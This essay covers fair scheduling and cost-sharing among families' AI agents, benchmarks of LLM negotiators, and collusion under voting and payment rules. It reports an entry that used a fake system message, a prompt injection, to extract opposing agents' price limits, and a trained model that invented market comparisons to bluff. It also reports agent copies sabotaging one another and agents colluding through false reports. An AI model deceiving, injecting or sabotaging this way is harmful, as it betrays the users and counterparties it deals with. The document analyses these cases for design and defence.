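In the proof, the last condition allows each day to be treated separately. On any one day, the absent families owe nothing and the riders are all in the same position, so they must split one trip equally. Anyone who thinks a family should have a smaller share in spring after a hard autumn would reject the last condition, and the proof would no longer apply.

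A reader in *A Fair Carpool Scheduling Algorithm* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion of the 1983 paper, raised the more practical objection that the rule treats driving as the same burden for everyone. The burden differs among Ames, Brandt and Costa.

### How far behind can a family fall?

Ajtai, Aspnes and colleagues (1997) proved in *Fairness in Scheduling* that, under the lowest-balance rule, no balance in a carpool of *n* families ever gets more than (*n* − 1)/2 trips away from zero, however long the carpool lasts and whoever turns up each day. The limit is one trip for three families and seven and a half for sixteen. No rule can guarantee a limit below (*n* − 1)/3 if someone picks each day's riders after seeing the balances.

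If the families know in advance who will ride on which days, some schedule will keep every family within one trip of its fair share, whatever the size of the group. Knowing attendance in advance doesn't help a group of three families, but the agents for sixteen families have good reason to ask for the whole term's attendance at the start.

The limit applies after every trip because a schedule can be equal at the end of the year but unfair for most of it. If Ames drove all autumn, Brandt all winter and Costa all spring, the totals would match, but by Christmas the others would have owed Ames many turns. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses the same requirement for repeated contests over one resource.

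In a very large pool, a limit of (*n* − 1)/2 is too high to be much use, and the number of trips matters more. *The Cube-Root Phenomenon in Online Carpooling* (Bansal, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) settled how fast unfairness can grow when two families share each trip. Under the lowest-balance rule, the worst case grows roughly with the cube root of the number of trips, so eight times as many trips can only about double it. The proof takes the number of trips each family has driven minus the number it has ridden as a passenger, and squares this difference. Each trip adds at most 2 to the sum of the squares. The new step shows that if one family's difference reaches *D*, then at that time or earlier, a number of families proportional to *D* must have had an average difference also proportional to *D*. Their squares add up to roughly *D*³, so reaching that point takes roughly *D*³ trips. Ajtai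 and colleagues had already shown that no rule without randomness can do better in general.

A rule that chooses drivers partly by chance can keep turns nearly even, as long as nobody changes their riding days in response to it. In November, Lei (2026) proved in *Online carpooling against an oblivious adversary* that under this condition the worst imbalance in driving turns grows only as the cube root of the logarithm of the number of trips. Families won't be using this rule soon, because its explicit bound on the imbalance is never below 300 trips, and the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist without giving a fast way to find them.

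Alternating turns within each pair of families is simpler than the lowest-balance rule, and sometimes better. Fiat and colleagues showed that if a family shares two-family trips with *d* others and the first turns are spread evenly, the number of trips it drives and the number it rides never differ by more than *d*/2, rounded up. In a pool of 100 families where each rides with only four others, the difference is at most two. Under the lowest-balance rule, it can reach 50 in the same pool if the sequence of requests and tie-breaks is unfavorable. Naor points out that alternating pairs need no trusted ledger, since any two participants only have to remember whose turn it is. That would suit families whose agents come from different companies.

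### One taxi, three front doors

Payments between families let one family do the driving while all of them share the cost. Ames could drive all 30 days and collect $40 each from Brandt and Costa. Each family would then bear $40, whereas under equal turns Ames bears $40 and the others bear $60 each. This keeps the cheapest plan, but it works only if an Ames parent is willing to drive every day.

An equal split is reasonable there because everyone gets the same lift. In a taxi example from coopgt's *Shapley Value*, a page on cooperative games, three passengers live at different distances along one road. Alone, they would pay $6, $12 and $42, but a shared taxi costs $42 in total, the fare to the furthest house. The table applies these fares to the three families and compares three ways of splitting the bill. "By use" means in proportion to the fares they would pay alone.

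| Family | Fare alone | Equal shares | By use | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | $6 | $14 | $4.20 | $2 |
| Brandt | $12 | $14 | $8.40 | $5 |
| Costa | $42 | $14 | $29.40 | $35 |

Splitting the fare equally would end the shared ride, because Ames would pay less by taking its own taxi for $6. Brandt would then owe half of the $42 fare and would leave too, so Costa would be back to paying the full fare.

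Under sharing by use, Ames and Brandt pay more than they would without Costa, even though giving everyone 30% off sounds fair. They pay $12.60 between them, but could share a taxi on their own for $12. The extra 60 cents goes towards a stretch of road that neither of them uses.

The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, charges each party its average added cost over all the orders in which the parties could join:

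share of *i* = average over all orders of [cost of those before *i* together with *i* − cost of those before *i*]

| Order of joining | Ames adds | Brandt adds | Costa adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames, Brandt, Costa | $6 | $6 | $30 |
| Ames, Costa, Brandt | $6 | $0 | $36 |
| Brandt, Ames, Costa | $0 | $12 | $30 |
| Brandt, Costa, Ames | $0 | $12 | $30 |
| Costa, Ames, Brandt | $0 | $0 | $42 |
| Costa, Brandt, Ames | $0 | $0 | $42 |
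| **Average** | **$2** | **$5** | **$35** |

When the taxi follows a single road, the shares are easier to calculate because the passengers still in the taxi split the fare for each stretch equally. All three share the first $6, Brandt and Costa share the next $6, and Costa pays the last $30 alone. *Fair Ride Allocation on a Line* (2020) traces this shortcut to work by Littlechild and Owen in 1973. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon University added a free fare calculator based on the Shapley value to its website Spliddit.

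The carpool's 1/*k* share is also a Shapley value. A group of families needs one trip on each day that any of them rides. If the families join in random order, a family adds a trip for a given day only if it comes first among that day's *k* riders, which happens with probability 1/*k*.

When the houses are not on one road, the calculation needs the price of a ride for every possible subgroup, which means seven prices for three families and 1,023 for ten. *Fair Sharing* (Levinger, Hazon and Azaria, 2019) presents a fast method for rides with a fixed drop-off order. It also proves that no fast exact method exists for rides without a fixed order unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the paper's simulations, the fixed-order method was a very good approximation when the taxi took the shortest route. A group the size of a family can compute the exact answer directly.

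People can still choose another split and use a rule only as the starting point. For example, a richer friend may want to pay extra for lodging, as some travellers did in the bookings that Paliskara and colleagues tested.

### Excuses, phantom passengers and expensive starters

The obvious way to cheat in the carpool is to claim that the car is at the garage. Under the lowest-balance rule, doing this once gains Brandt little, because another family drives, Brandt's balance drops by a third of a trip, and Brandt is still next in line. But if Brandt makes the excuse every day, its balance reaches −10 after 30 days of three-family trips. The limit of one trip no longer holds, because it assumes that the family furthest behind actually drives. The families would need a point, say −2, at which Brandt must drive, find a substitute or pay. If the payment is less than a trip costs the drivers, Brandt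 could save money by continuing to make the excuse.

A family can't avoid its turn by staying at home on the day it is due, because it will be due again when it returns. The proof of the (*n* − 1)/2 limit holds even if a family plans its absences around the ledger. However, a family could still avoid driving on icy Fridays and volunteer for sunny Tuesdays, since both count as one trip. The agents could give harder trips more weight, and Bansal and colleagues' result still holds when each trip has a weight between 0 and 1.

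A driver can also gain extra credit by recording a passenger who wasn't there. Suppose Ames drives only Brandt but records Costa as a passenger too. Ames gains 2/3 of a trip instead of 1/2, Brandt loses 1/3 instead of 1/2, and Costa loses 1/3 despite staying home. Brandt benefits from the false entry and has no reason to complain, so Costa's agent should have to confirm it.

Splitting a bill equally encourages extravagance, because a $30 starter costs the person who orders it only $10 when three families share the bill. Splitting it by use requires agreement on what counts as use. If Costa claims that it would otherwise have taken a $20 shuttle, its share falls from $29.40 to $22.11, and Brandt's rises to $13.26, which is more than a taxi of its own. The Shapley value has the same weakness if families can invent their alternatives, so the agents should use published fares to known addresses.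 They also have to agree whether to count people or families. If two Costas are in the taxi, they pay $37 when the rule counts people and $35 when it counts families.

These shares always add up to the bill, unlike VCG payments, but they don't protect against lying as VCG does. That protection matters less here than it did for the pick-up time, because a fare or an attendance record is far easier to check than how much Ames values a 4:30 pick-up.

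### What goes in the ledger

For each trip, the agents need to record who rode, who drove and how much the trip counts, and every family whose balance changes needs to confirm the record. The agents also need rules for ties, late cancellations and families that join mid-year before the first trip. If newcomers start at zero, a family with a large debt could leave and rejoin to clear it.

Every agent must have the same version of the driving ledger, as with a shared calendar. A wrong ledger entry changes who drives next and possibly many later turns, whereas a mismatched calendar entry spoils only one meeting.

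As with the planning evening, the agents don't need to give reasons, so Brandt's agent can just write "unavailable". The ledger still shows which days each family was away, which is a reason to keep it among the families and delete old entries once the balances are settled.

No published test seems to have had language-model agents keep track of driving turns or divide a household bill. The closest work has different aims. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), self-interested agents negotiate how to redistribute the rewards of a joint task, guided by estimates of each agent's Shapley value. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) asked people and models to judge divisions of goods. Both groups called a division fair more often when nobody preferred someone else's share than when it only guaranteed each person a proportional share by their own valuation. Neither paper shows whether an agent would admit that it was its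 own family's turn to drive.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4 playing a repeated game in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. People usually learn to take turns, but GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, although a change to its prompt improved coordination significantly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well behave differently. In a carpool, it is safer to have an ordinary program keep the balances and name the next driver, so that taking turns doesn't depend on whether a model gives way.

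## Can another person's agent take advantage of yours?

When no fixed rule picks the plan, the result depends partly on which agent gives way first. An agent that gives way too easily exposes its user to *exploitation*, in which another user gains at their expense because their agent is weak. The stronger agent can do this without lies or tricks, and may only need to keep asking for what its user wants.

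### Closing a deal and still losing

Suppose Brandt wants to buy a bicycle that an Ames child has outgrown. Ames would accept any price from $50 up, and Brandt would pay up to $90. Negotiators call the overlap, from $50 to $90, the *zone of possible agreement*. Neither family loses by a sale in this range, but an agent can still get its user a poor price.

*Outcome optimality* is the share of the available value that an agent wins for its user. It runs from 0, for the other side's favourite acceptable outcome, to 1, for the user's own. For a buyer,

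outcome optimality = (buyer's limit − agreed price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

At $80, Brandt's agent scores (90 − 80) / (90 − 50) = 0.25 and Ames's agent scores 0.75. At $90, Brandt's agent scores 0, although it bought the bicycle and stayed within its limit.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, applies this measure to two kinds of task. In the calendar tasks, an agent manages its user's calendar for one day and receives a meeting request from another agent. It has a score from 0 to 1 for how much its user likes each slot. At least three slots are free in both calendars, but the requester always starts by asking for a time when the user is busy. In the marketplace tasks, a buyer's agent haggles over one product with a seller's agent whose opening price is above the buyer's limit. Each negotiation lasts at most ten rounds.

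Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini 3 Flash always on the other side. It tested each model with a basic prompt that described only the model's role and tools, and with a defensive prompt that also told the model to consult every available source and push for the best outcome for its user.

The agents completed nearly every task. But in the marketplace, all four models scored at or near zero, meaning the buyers paid almost as much as they were willing to. They did better on meeting times, though still below the midpoint on average. The defensive prompt helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

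### Luck, neglect and wasted effort

An agent that accepts every first offer will sometimes get a good deal by luck. Microsoft therefore also scored *due diligence*, how often an agent made the same choice as a simple rule-based negotiator. That negotiator gathers the facts first, opens with a position that favours its user, and concedes only after trying the better options. A cut-off of 0.5 on each score divides the tasks into four groups.

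| | Careless process | Careful process |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Lucky | Robust |
| Poor outcome | Negligent | Ineffective |

In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of tasks. The other three models were ineffective in roughly 90%, meaning they bargained carefully but still got a bad price. Telling them to try harder would probably not have been enough.

The calendar results were much better. Every model was robust in more than half the tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90%. If 90% of its outcomes scored at least 0.5, its average was at least 0.45, so Microsoft's general conclusion that outcomes were poor seems too harsh for the meeting times this model negotiated. GPT-4.1, however, once double-booked its user by accepting the requester's first proposal without checking the calendar.

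Microsoft then added counterparties that tried to manipulate the agent. Some followed prepared strategies, such as applying pressure or probing for information, and others improvised strange tactics. In the calendar tasks, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to deal with them at all. When the other three models engaged, their scores dropped substantially. Agents refused more often in the marketplace, perhaps because a pushy seller is easier to recognise than a pushy colleague. The scores of those that did engage there were already low, so they had little room to fall.

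### Opposed preferences and ordinary families

Microsoft built the calendar tasks so that the slots one user liked best were the ones the other liked least. Any change of slot that helped one user therefore hurt the other. Families who want to share a carpool rarely have such opposed preferences.

If only Ames and Brandt were choosing a pick-up time, Ames's agent would score 0 for accepting 5:00, because that is Brandt's favourite. Yet 5:00 is worth $6 to Ames and $13 to the two users combined, more than any other time. To score 1, the agent would have to insist on 4:30, which is worth nothing to Brandt. A low score is therefore good evidence of a weak agent only when the two users want opposite things.

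In CalBench, Zou and colleagues instead treated scheduling as cooperation. This is closer to most family plans, but it is a weaker test of how an agent handles someone who wants to exploit it.

Microsoft also acknowledges that its scores ignore relationships. Pushing hard for a slot may be unwise when the other person is a senior executive or a neighbour who drives your child home. Each task is a single encounter, whereas families in a carpool meet again the next week.

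### Haggling with a program

When both sides run on language models, it is hard to tell a skilled agent from one with a weak opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this with TERMS-Bench, a test in which the opponent is programmed. Formulas set the opponent's prices and decide when it accepts or walks away, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. A seller lowers its price by a fraction of the distance to the lowest price it would accept, with some random noise. If it is asking $110 and would accept $50, conceding a fifth of the distance brings its next price to about $98. More urgent sellers concede faster.

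Each of 13 models took part in 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no price that both sides could accept. The table covers the other two-thirds and counts a failed deal as zero.

| Agent | Deals closed | Share of value won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.53 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.19 |
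| A program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 0.39 |

In TERMS-Bench, as in Microsoft's test, the number of deals an agent closes is a poor guide to their quality. But GPT-5.4, which won almost nothing in Microsoft's marketplace, won about half of the value in TERMS-Bench. The opponent in TERMS-Bench is designed to concede, while Microsoft's seller was a language model that could refuse to. An agent's score therefore depends partly on its opponent, and a family can't assume that an agent with a good score will do well against the neighbours' agent.

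Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the opponent's wording reflected its real attitude. When it did, all 13 models won slightly less, by between 0.009 and 0.063, even though they had better clues. For four models, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their decisions erratic. The effect shrank when the agents negotiated over real products and could see typical prices from Amazon, so an outside reference point seems to give some protection.

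In another experiment, the researchers gave agents extra information about their opponents. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a calculated reference strategy. Giving it the actual facts closed the whole gap. A user's limit is therefore especially valuable to the other side's agent, so Brandt's agent should not reveal it while bargaining over the bicycle.

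### What delay costs, and to whom

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu had language models play a buyer and a seller who must agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, when only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They compared the models with a theoretical ideal, the *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and each side draws the right conclusions from the offers it sees. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations in all.

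They agreed 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the possible value, before any allowance for delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, while the ideal negotiators needed 1.25. In the model, waiting shrinks each side's gain:

value of a deal in round *t* = profit × δ^(*t* − 1)

δ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents patience. A profit of $100 in round three is worth $81 if δ is 0.9, but only $16 if δ is 0.4. After this adjustment, the language models kept 66.2% of the possible value, compared with 96.4% for the ideal.

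That gap matters less to families than it appears to. Liang and Xu treat the adjusted figure as a stress test for cases where delay is a problem, and two agents can exchange three offers in seconds. Delay would be a problem for the carpool if a parent had to approve every offer, because three rounds could then take three evenings.

The models also split the value more evenly than theory predicts, so they only partly exploited a weak position. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, it got 40% of the value, whereas an ideal seller would have left it about 13%. When the buyer was the patient one, it got 71% instead of the predicted 91%.

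The oldest models sometimes accepted deals that hurt their own users. Models in the lowest of three tiers agreed to a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject such deals. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero in the top tier (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max). An ordinary program could catch these errors by checking each deal against the user's limit before the agent accepts it.

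### If the other family has the better model

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the financial cost of having the weaker agent. Buyers' and sellers' agents haggled over real products, from electronics to houses. The researchers first had two copies of DeepSeek-R1 negotiate as a baseline, then replaced one copy with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen2.5 model. All of these models are now old.

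| Who had the weaker model | Effect on that side |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Paid 1% to 2% more |
| Seller | Received 7% to 14% less |

The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages probably reflect mostly houses. A family sharing a taxi or agreeing on a pick-up time has no buyer or seller, so the figures don't apply directly.

Among newer models, using a weaker agent also hurts sellers more than buyers. In Liang and Xu's study, a buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller got 37.9% of the value with GPT-5.2 and 35.2% with the weaker GPT-5-mini. A seller facing a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 62.1% with GPT-5.2 but only 47.7% with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly because it held out longer.

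A more capable model doesn't always get its user better terms. Liang and Xu cite Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace in which employees' agents traded real belongings, as support for the common view that it does. Their own results fit that view when comparing models from the same company, but not across companies. Qwen3-Max found efficient deals almost as often as its top-tier rivals, but as a seller it kept only 27% of the value against them, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% in the same role.

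Both agents were told how patient each side was, and these instructions explained far more of the variation in the split than the model's tier did. A user could therefore gain by having their agent claim to be in no hurry, even if that isn't true. But the agents in the study had no reason to doubt the figures they were given, while a neighbour's agent might doubt such a claim.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that an agent can get a bad deal even without a stronger opponent. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases. With a generous budget, agents tended to accept the first price that fell within it, and some paid more than the listed retail price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it. Telling an agent "up to $90, but the normal price is $60" at least gives it a lower price to bargain towards.

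### Warm agents and planted instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents met in over 180,000 negotiations, from simple sales to contracts with several issues. Friendly and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold ones, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

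One entry in the competition, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to win much value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport like a therapist, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well on both the value it won and how the other side felt about the negotiation. An agent with a pleasant manner may therefore still be trying to take advantage of yours. The competition doesn't establish that warmth caused the better results, because the entries differed in many other ways.

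Another successful entry, "Inject+Voss", used *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions for an AI model inside ordinary-looking text. It sent a fake system message asking the other agent to list its opening offer, next offer, and best and final offer, with a promise that "Inject+Voss" would not see the answers. Many agents complied, revealing the limit they most needed to hide.

A person would probably see through this at once, but an agent might not, so it is safer to give the agent only the data it needs (data minimisation). For example, a small separate program could hold Brandt's $90 limit and report to the negotiating agent only whether an offer is acceptable.

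### One source that keeps lying

An agent can also lose out by believing a false claim. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with four scripted "scouts" that sent reports to a Claude agent. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions per run, such as which of two routes to take, and could learn about the world only from the scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

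As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in every scenario. Spotting a liar seems to improve with general capability, unlike bargaining, which depends heavily on the other side's model.

Agents have fewer chances to catch a lie in the carpool. Brandt's and Costa's agents can contradict Ames's agent if it claims that the school gate closes at 4:45, but they have no other report to compare with its claim that 4:30 is worth $20 to Ames. Groups of agents that doubted everything would do even worse on hidden profiles. Anthropic notes that people balance trust and doubt with help from institutions such as courts and reputations, which agents lack. Neighbouring families do have reputations, though, and an agent could use them if it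 kept a record of past claims.

### A greedy party among six

Most of these experiments involve two sides. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues used six in *scoreable games*, which adapt an exercise for teaching negotiation. The parties discuss a building project with five open issues, such as how tall a tower should be. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds of proposals, the lead party makes a final offer. The offer passes if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the lead party and one other that has a veto. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 possible deals would pass, and only 12 satisfy all six parties.

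Some versions include a greedy party, which tries to maximise its own points, or a saboteur, which tries to prevent a deal. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with other models. The table shows how often the final offer passed, with the 2024 results for GPT-4 in the first column.

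| Who is uncooperative | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| One ordinary party is greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| The lead party is greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Everyone is greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| One saboteur | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| One saboteur with a chosen victim | 58% | 70% | 85% |

A greedy lead party did harm with all three models, since it can veto every deal and makes the final offer. Greed on all sides was disastrous with two of the models. But one ordinary greedy party lowered the success rate only with GPT-4. With the two newer models, the group agreed more often, possibly because the others conceded earlier. The greedy party also scored higher than when it cooperated. A group of agents can therefore seem to cooperate better because one of them is taking advantage of the rest.

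The repeat runs had only 20 games per condition, so the rise from 55% to 80% is a difference of five games. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found errors in the original code and success rates that varied widely between games. Mistral-Small, for instance, succeeded 80% of the time in one game and never in another. The researchers concluded that the games are a poor way to rank models, although they again found that greed affected individual scores.

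The paper also tests a simple program in which the parties take turns improving the current deal for themselves, one random issue at a time, and each stops once the deal meets its minimum. This program satisfied all six parties in 47% of the basic games, compared with 33% for GPT-4 and at most 5% for either model in the table's last two columns. It probably did well because each party stops when it has enough.

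### Training a small model to hold out

Microsoft researchers have since tried to remove this weakness through training. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), Hua, Huang and colleagues describe SocialRL, a method in which a model negotiates many times and is rewarded for what it wins for its user. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which is small enough for some personal devices, and used six kinds of negotiation, two of them adapted from SocialReasoning-Bench. The table shows the average share of the available value that each model won in those two.

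| Task | Before training | After training on that task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 30.1% | 54.0% | 67.3% | 70.2% |
| Marketplace | 17.4% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 98.5% |

GPT-4.1 scored 80.4% in the adapted marketplace, compared with near zero in Microsoft's original. The adapted version used different opponents, which again suggests that the opponent and the set-up matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, so at least one newer model can bargain very hard without this training.

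Before training, the small model opened at about 96% of its limit as a marketplace buyer, and 62% of its first messages revealed that limit or its budget. After training, it opened at 36% and almost never revealed either. But marketplace training did not improve its performance on the calendar tasks, and calendar training made it worse at haggling and at job negotiations.

Training also taught the model to bluff. In another haggling task, based on Craigslist listings, the share of messages that cited market prices or similar items rose from 3.7% to 29.6% after the first stage of training. The task supplied no such information, so the model had invented some of these comparisons. The researchers count this as a fault, and a family might agree if their agent invented a rival offer to get a cheaper bicycle from a neighbour.

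In the calendar tasks, the model bargained harder but scheduled fewer meetings than a version trained only on the marketplace.

| Calendar outcome | Before calendar training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting booked | 92% | 74% |
| User's best available slot | 16% | 38% |
| Nothing of value to the user | 63% | 35% |

The score gives zero both to having no meeting and to a meeting in the user's worst slot. Worthless meetings fell from 55% of cases to 9%, while cases with no meeting rose from 8% to 26%. That is a good trade if the user can easily do without the meeting. But for a family with a child waiting at school, no pick-up is much worse than a badly timed one, and training on a score that treats them as equal would teach an agent the wrong priorities.

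### Would tougher agents help the carpool?

Suppose Brandt will accept any time and no family gains anything without a carpool. The agents for Ames and Costa can each either give way or hold out for their family's favourite time.

| | Costa's agent gives way | Costa's agent holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Ames's agent gives way | 5:00, total $17 | 5:30, total $13 |
| Ames's agent holds out | 4:30, total $14 | No carpool, total $0 |

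If Costa's agent gives way, holding out raises Ames's gain from $6 to $12. If Costa's agent also holds out, Ames gets nothing whether or not Ames's agent gives way, because 5:30 is worthless to Ames. Ames's agent therefore has no reason to give way, but Costa's agent does, because 4:30 is still worth $2 to Costa. The likely result is 4:30, and Ames would get it by having less to lose rather than a cleverer agent. Costa could buy a tougher agent, but if both agents hold out, none of the three families gets a carpool.

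Agents that are too accommodating also hurt the group. If Brandt's agent says that any time is fine, the other agents can compare only the Ames and Costa columns. Those total $14 at 4:30, $10 at 5:00 and $8 at 5:30, so even well-meaning agents would pick 4:30. Brandt would get nothing, and the group would get $3 less than if Brandt's agent had stated its family's preferences.

The most useful kind of toughness is therefore what Microsoft scores as due diligence: checking the facts, naming the user's preferred option first and refusing a clash. An agent can do all of this and still accept some compromises. It also needs to know what its family would lose without a deal, which the carpool table doesn't show.

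Persistent agents can end up sabotaging one another when they misread each other's actions. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and asked a person to step in.

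The families can reduce what an agent gains by being stubborn before the negotiation starts. A rule that removes the gain from lying, such as the median, also leaves little to gain by holding out. Brandt's and Costa's agents could join forces against a stubborn Ames, although an alliance can be abused too. The simplest step is to agree on what happens if the talks fail. If the fallback is a 5:00 carpool, Ames's agent can no longer threaten the others with no carpool. The choice of fallback needs care, because if it were 4:30, Ames's agent could get its favourite time just by refusing to discuss any other.

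## Could some families' agents combine against the others?

If Ames's agent holds out for 4:30, Brandt's and Costa's agents can work together against it, and few people would object. Working together is *collusion* only if the agreement is secret or unauthorised and harms the other parties. If Brandt and Costa are neighbours who like to ride together, their agents can arrange that without harming Ames. The two agents can also announce that both families would accept 5:30, because Ames's agent can then respond. They collude if they secretly agree to report false figures. An agent can also collude without its own family's knowledge, by making a deal that the parents would have refused.

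### Two false reports that pay for each other

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), which charges each family for the effect of its report on the others, protects against one liar but not always against two. Suppose Brandt's and Costa's agents each report $30 for 5:30 and tell the truth about the other times. Then 5:30 wins with a total of $60, against $14 and $17 for the other times. Brandt pays nothing, because 5:30 would still have won with Costa's $30 alone, so Brandt's report doesn't affect the others. Costa pays nothing for the same reason, since Brandt's $30 would also have been enough.

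| | Honest reports | Both report $30 for 5:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen time | 5:00 | 5:30 |
| Total payments | $6 | $0 |
| Ames's net gain | $4 | $0 |
| Brandt's net gain | $3 | $5 |
| Costa's net gain | $4 | $8 |
| True value to the group | $17 | $13 |

Smaller lies would have the same effect. Brandt could report $13 and Costa $14, and neither figure would look odd beside Ames's honest $12 for 4:30. The three families' net gains would also total $13 instead of $11, because no money leaves the group. Anyone who checked only how much the families kept would count the collusion as an improvement.

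Each agent does depend on the other to keep its word, as the net gains show.

| | Costa's agent is honest | Costa's agent reports $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt's agent is honest | Brandt $3, Costa $4 | Brandt $5, Costa $0 |
| Brandt's agent reports $30 | Brandt −$1, Costa $8 | Brandt $5, Costa $8 |

If Costa's agent talks Brandt's into lying and then reports honestly, Costa still gets $8, while Brandt pays $6 for a time worth $5. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (Feri, Gantner and colleagues, 2012) describes a laboratory experiment with people under this kind of rule. There was little collusion when members of a subgroup could not talk, even though everyone knew everyone's preferences and a simple joint strategy was available. Collusion took hold only when they could talk. Personal agents can usually message one another easily.

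Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed Clarke's version of the payment for automated agents but listed manipulation by coalitions as an unsolved problem. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) shows that collusion substantially degrades VCG auctions only when coalitions are large. That is more reassuring for an auction with hundreds of bidders than for a three-family carpool, where any two families are a majority.

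All three agents could also inflate their reports for 5:00, so that nobody pays anything and the families keep the full $17. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) points out that no mechanism can stop all the bidders from inflating their prices together. In an auction the buyer bears the cost, but in the carpool the only loser is whoever would have received the $6.

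### When the median rule holds, and when it doesn't

A mechanism is *group strategy-proof* if no group of parties can make every member better off by misreporting together. According to *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017), VCG lacks this property. The median rule has it when preferences are single-peaked, as they are for the carpool times.

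Under the median rule, the carpool leaves at 5:00. Costa already names the latest time, so to make the carpool later, Ames or Brandt would have to name a later time than its true favourite. Both prefer 5:00 to 5:30, so whichever did so would be worse off. For example, Brandt could help Costa get 5:30 by naming that time, but the value to Brandt would fall from $7 to $5. The same argument applies to making the carpool earlier and to any number of families, because moving the median always requires at least one family to vote against its own interest.

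Costa could compensate Brandt, though. It gains $4 from the change, so it could pay Brandt $3, leaving both families $1 better off and Ames $6 worse off. Group strategy-proofness covers false reports but not side payments. *Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) shows that the median rule can withstand bribes if the group may choose any point on a line and each person's loss grows in proportion to the distance from their preferred point, but not if there are only a few separate options, such as three pick-up times.

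Schummer also proves that, when the number of options is finite and people may value them in a wide range of ways, a rule is safe from bribes only if one person's report never affects another's payoff. For a shared pick-up time, that means fixing the time in advance. Letting Brandt decide alone wouldn't help, because Costa could pay Brandt. The result holds even if part of a bribe's value is lost in the transfer, so a bribe can also be a favour, such as taking a turn at driving.

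These results describe a worst case in which the two conspirators trust each other completely and nobody makes a counter-offer. If Ames's agent heard about Costa's $3 offer, it could offer Brandt more to stick with 5:00, because Ames would lose $6 from the change and Costa can gain only $4. The families would then keep the best time, but Ames would be paying Brandt for a vote Brandt was going to cast anyway.

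Plans with more than one part are open to collusion even without bribes. Suppose the families are planning a Saturday party, and the rule picks the median of the proposed start times and the median of the proposed end times.

| | Preferred start | Preferred end |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1:00 | 6:00 |
| Brandt | 2:00 | 5:00 |
| Costa | 3:00 | 7:00 |
| Honest result | 2:00 | 6:00 |
| Result if Ames and Brandt trade votes | 1:00 | 5:00 |

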